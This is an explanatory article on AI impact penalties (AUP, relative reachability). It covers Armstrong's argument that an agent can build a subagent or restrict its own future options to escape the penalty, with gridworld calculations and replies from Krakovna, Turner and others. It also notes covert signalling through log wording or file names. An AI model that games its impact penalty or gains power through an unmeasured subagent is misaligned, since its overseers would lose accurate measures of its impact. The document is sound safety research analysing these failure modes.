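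If the rollout policy is inaction, the agent needs a signal to show that its inaction is real. Armstrong suggests that the signal could be an action with a very small impact or a no-op with extra information attached. The stricter rollout formula, which scores each later step separately, doesn't prevent this.

Whether the signal works depends on how the program classifies it. If the program treats a no-op with a message as an ordinary no-op, the penalty is zero and the subagent is free to act. If the program treats the signal as a separate action, it compares a rollout where the subagent has received the signal with one where it hasn't. When a single signal frees the subagent permanently, the subagent's later actions appear only in the first rollout, so the agent receives a penalty for sending the signal. To keep the penalty low, the subagent would have to require a new signal at every step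 and restore the auxiliary values whenever the signals stopped.

A designer should check that the agent has only one way to do nothing and can't attach a message to it. This is easy to check in a gridworld but harder with a coding agent, which could send a signal through the wording of a log entry or the name of a temporary file.

Krakovna was not convinced by Armstrong's proposal. An agent that builds the subagent and then does nothing forever never pursues any auxiliary reward, so she asked what it meant for the subagent to respond to such a policy. She also doubted that the subagent could keep every auxiliary value at its baseline level, for rollouts of every length, unless it also did nothing.

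Armstrong answered that the agent pursues an auxiliary reward only in the simulation, after a number of no-ops. The subagent's task is easy if it can recognise this simulated policy immediately, but if it has to wait until the no-ops end, it must keep enough control to adjust many different values. This gives the agent a reason to build a subagent that quickly gains control over the auxiliary rewards, which is the kind of power AUP is meant to discourage.

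Flo, who summarized the first of these posts for a newsletter, raised a related objection. Many of Armstrong's schemes require the subagent to weaken the agent so that the agent's auxiliary values don't rise, but building a machine that will do this should itself incur a large penalty unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong replied that the subagent may need to respect the penalty only on its first action.

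### Why the comparison becomes close to initial inaction

In the later, illustrated post, Armstrong accepts that the subagent can't become completely free if the rollout policy is inaction and the agent actually does nothing. The real and simulated situations are then the same, so the subagent can't tell them apart.

Suppose the agent builds the subagent at time $b$ and takes the no-op from then on. In a deterministic environment, its actual future is the same as the rollout predicted just after the build:

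$$s_{b+1+k} = I^k(s_{b+1}).$$

The other rollout consists of the states $I^{k+1}(s_b)$, where the agent does nothing from time $b$ onward and so never builds the subagent. The penalty for the build therefore compares everything that happens afterwards with what would have happened if the agent had been idle since time $b$. This is the initial inaction baseline with a later starting point.

The agent has more control than under a true initial inaction baseline, because it chooses when the comparison starts. It also receives a single penalty in advance, instead of one at every step. Krakovna pointed out that this can be an advantage when the ordinary stepwise penalty would penalize the agent repeatedly, as on the winding road.

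Armstrong argues that the change weakens AUP in particular, because AUP limits what the agent could do, while the new comparison mainly limits what the subagent actually does. The illustrated post shows this with a robot that has to reach a blue button and is 8 moves from a red button, which again provides the auxiliary reward. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns and passes close to the red button, while a detour takes 28. With a heavy penalty for gains in auxiliary value, the robot takes the detour.

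A subagent can take the direct route. Even when the subagent is one move from the red button, the first robot is still eight moves away and can't give it orders. With a discount factor of 0.9, the auxiliary value is therefore still 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Building the subagent is worthwhile if the construction takes fewer than 19 turns and doesn't incur a penalty. If the direct route ran over the red button, the subagent would press it and the auxiliary value would rise to 1, so the subagent would have to take the detour.

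This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the subagent's abilities would count as the robot's own.

Penalties for losses are harder to evade. Suppose the robot has to give its legs to the subagent, and the red button is 15 moves away. The robot can no longer reach the button itself, so its auxiliary value falls from 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, to 0 unless it keeps the ability to order the subagent to the button in time.

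Relative reachability with the truncated difference therefore still works when there is a subagent and the baseline is initial inaction. The absolute difference, which AUP uses, still prevents the robot from losing too much ability but largely fails to stop the robot and subagent together from gaining power. Armstrong compares the resulting behaviour to carrying no cash but keeping a bank card that can be used to withdraw some at any time.

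In a comment on the first post, Turner noted that Armstrong's examples implicitly give the agent extra abilities, such as issuing requests and installing any program in the subagent. He still called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in impact measurement. Turner then proposed using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward, since an agent can't become better at earning its task reward without the measure showing it. However, this measure would not register a broken vase if breaking it made no difference to the task.

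In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said this research could do harm by creating a false sense of security. Someone might deploy an advanced agent with a penalty that seems to work and leave out other safeguards, and the agent might then find a way to game the penalty.

### Paying to restrict future options

Armstrong considers the subagent a special case of a broader problem. If a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong raised this in a comment on Krakovna's July 2020 post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, and called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if its future self would have different preferences, so it may be willing to give something up now to limit its later choices.

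*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives an example with two buttons. A robot gets a task reward of 2 for reaching a blue button eight moves east of its start. The auxiliary reward is 1 for reaching a red button, which is seven moves from both the start and the blue button. The direct route to the blue button passes three squares north of the red button, while a 46-move detour takes the robot up to 30 moves away from the red button.

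With a discount factor of 0.7, the auxiliary value is 0.7⁷, or 0.082, at the start, and 0.7³, or 0.343, at the closest point of the direct route. The stepwise penalty for each move is the change in this value relative to standing still. On the direct route, the value rises by 0.261 and then falls by the same amount, so the penalties add up to 0.521. On the detour, it falls almost to zero and then rises again, for a total penalty of 0.165.

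The robot can also block itself from moving south for the next 31 turns, which takes no time. Reaching the red button would then take 34 turns, because the robot would have to wait above it until the block ended and then move south three times. The auxiliary value drops from 0.082 to almost zero, and the robot receives a single penalty of 0.082. It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because moving east doesn't let it reach the red button any sooner.

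The table uses a penalty weight of 1. The task reward and penalty columns are for a discount factor of 0.7.

| What the robot does | Task reward | Penalty | Total, discount 0.7 | Total, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the direct route | 0.115 | 0.521 | −0.41 | 1.77 |
| Takes the detour | 0.000 | 0.165 | −0.16 | 0.87 |
| Blocks itself, then takes the direct route | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.03 | 1.62 |

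With a discount factor of 0.7, the robot can do better than standing still only by blocking itself. Strangely, it gives up the option of going south because that option affected the penalty, even though it never intended to go south.

Following Armstrong, we calculated these totals by discounting the task reward for the time it takes to arrive but not discounting the penalties in the same way. If we discount both, the direct route gives −0.02, the detour −0.03 and the block 0.03, so blocking is still the best choice.

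The ranking depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, a few more or fewer steps hardly change the auxiliary value, so the penalty for the direct route is only 0.076. Putting the red button out of reach for 34 turns reduces the value by 0.222, so the robot does better without the block.

A shorter block of 12 turns still gives the robot enough time to reach the blue button without any further penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for this block is 0.072, slightly less than the penalty for the direct route. A high discount factor therefore doesn't remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself if it can choose for how long.

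### Whether a different baseline or formula helps

Changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. With the starting state or initial inaction as the baseline, the comparison robot stays seven moves from the red button, and the actual robot receives a penalty on every turn that it is closer or further away than that. On the direct route with a discount factor of 0.7, these penalties add up to 0.82. The robot could reduce them by making itself unable to ever reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

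*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to the deviation measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on the best policy available to the agent, so they change when the agent has fewer actions. A measure that only compares features of the two states, such as the number of broken vases, doesn't have this problem. But without rollouts it misses the vase falling from the balcony.

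The inconsistency disappears formally if the state includes the restriction. "The robot can't go south" then becomes a fact about the environment, like a locked door. The penalty depends only on the previous state and the current one, as an ordinary reward might, and an agent that maximizes such a reward is time-consistent. However, the robot still blocks itself in the same circumstances. Armstrong concludes that the two descriptions are almost equivalent, so the formal solution doesn't remove the unwanted incentive.

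A commenter below the post suggested having a program outside the agent compute the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. In the button example, the robot would then receive the full penalty of 0.521 for the direct route even if it had blocked itself. The program must not accept the agent's account of its restrictions. Otherwise, the agent could promise always to follow the policy with the lowest penalty, and the program would leave every other option out of the calculation.

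This solution works when the restriction is a setting in the agent's software. It is harder to apply when the agent restricts itself by changing its surroundings, for example by locking a gate and throwing away the key. The program would have to ignore the locked gate to remove the incentive, but if the gate also keeps other people out, locking it is a side effect that the penalty should count.
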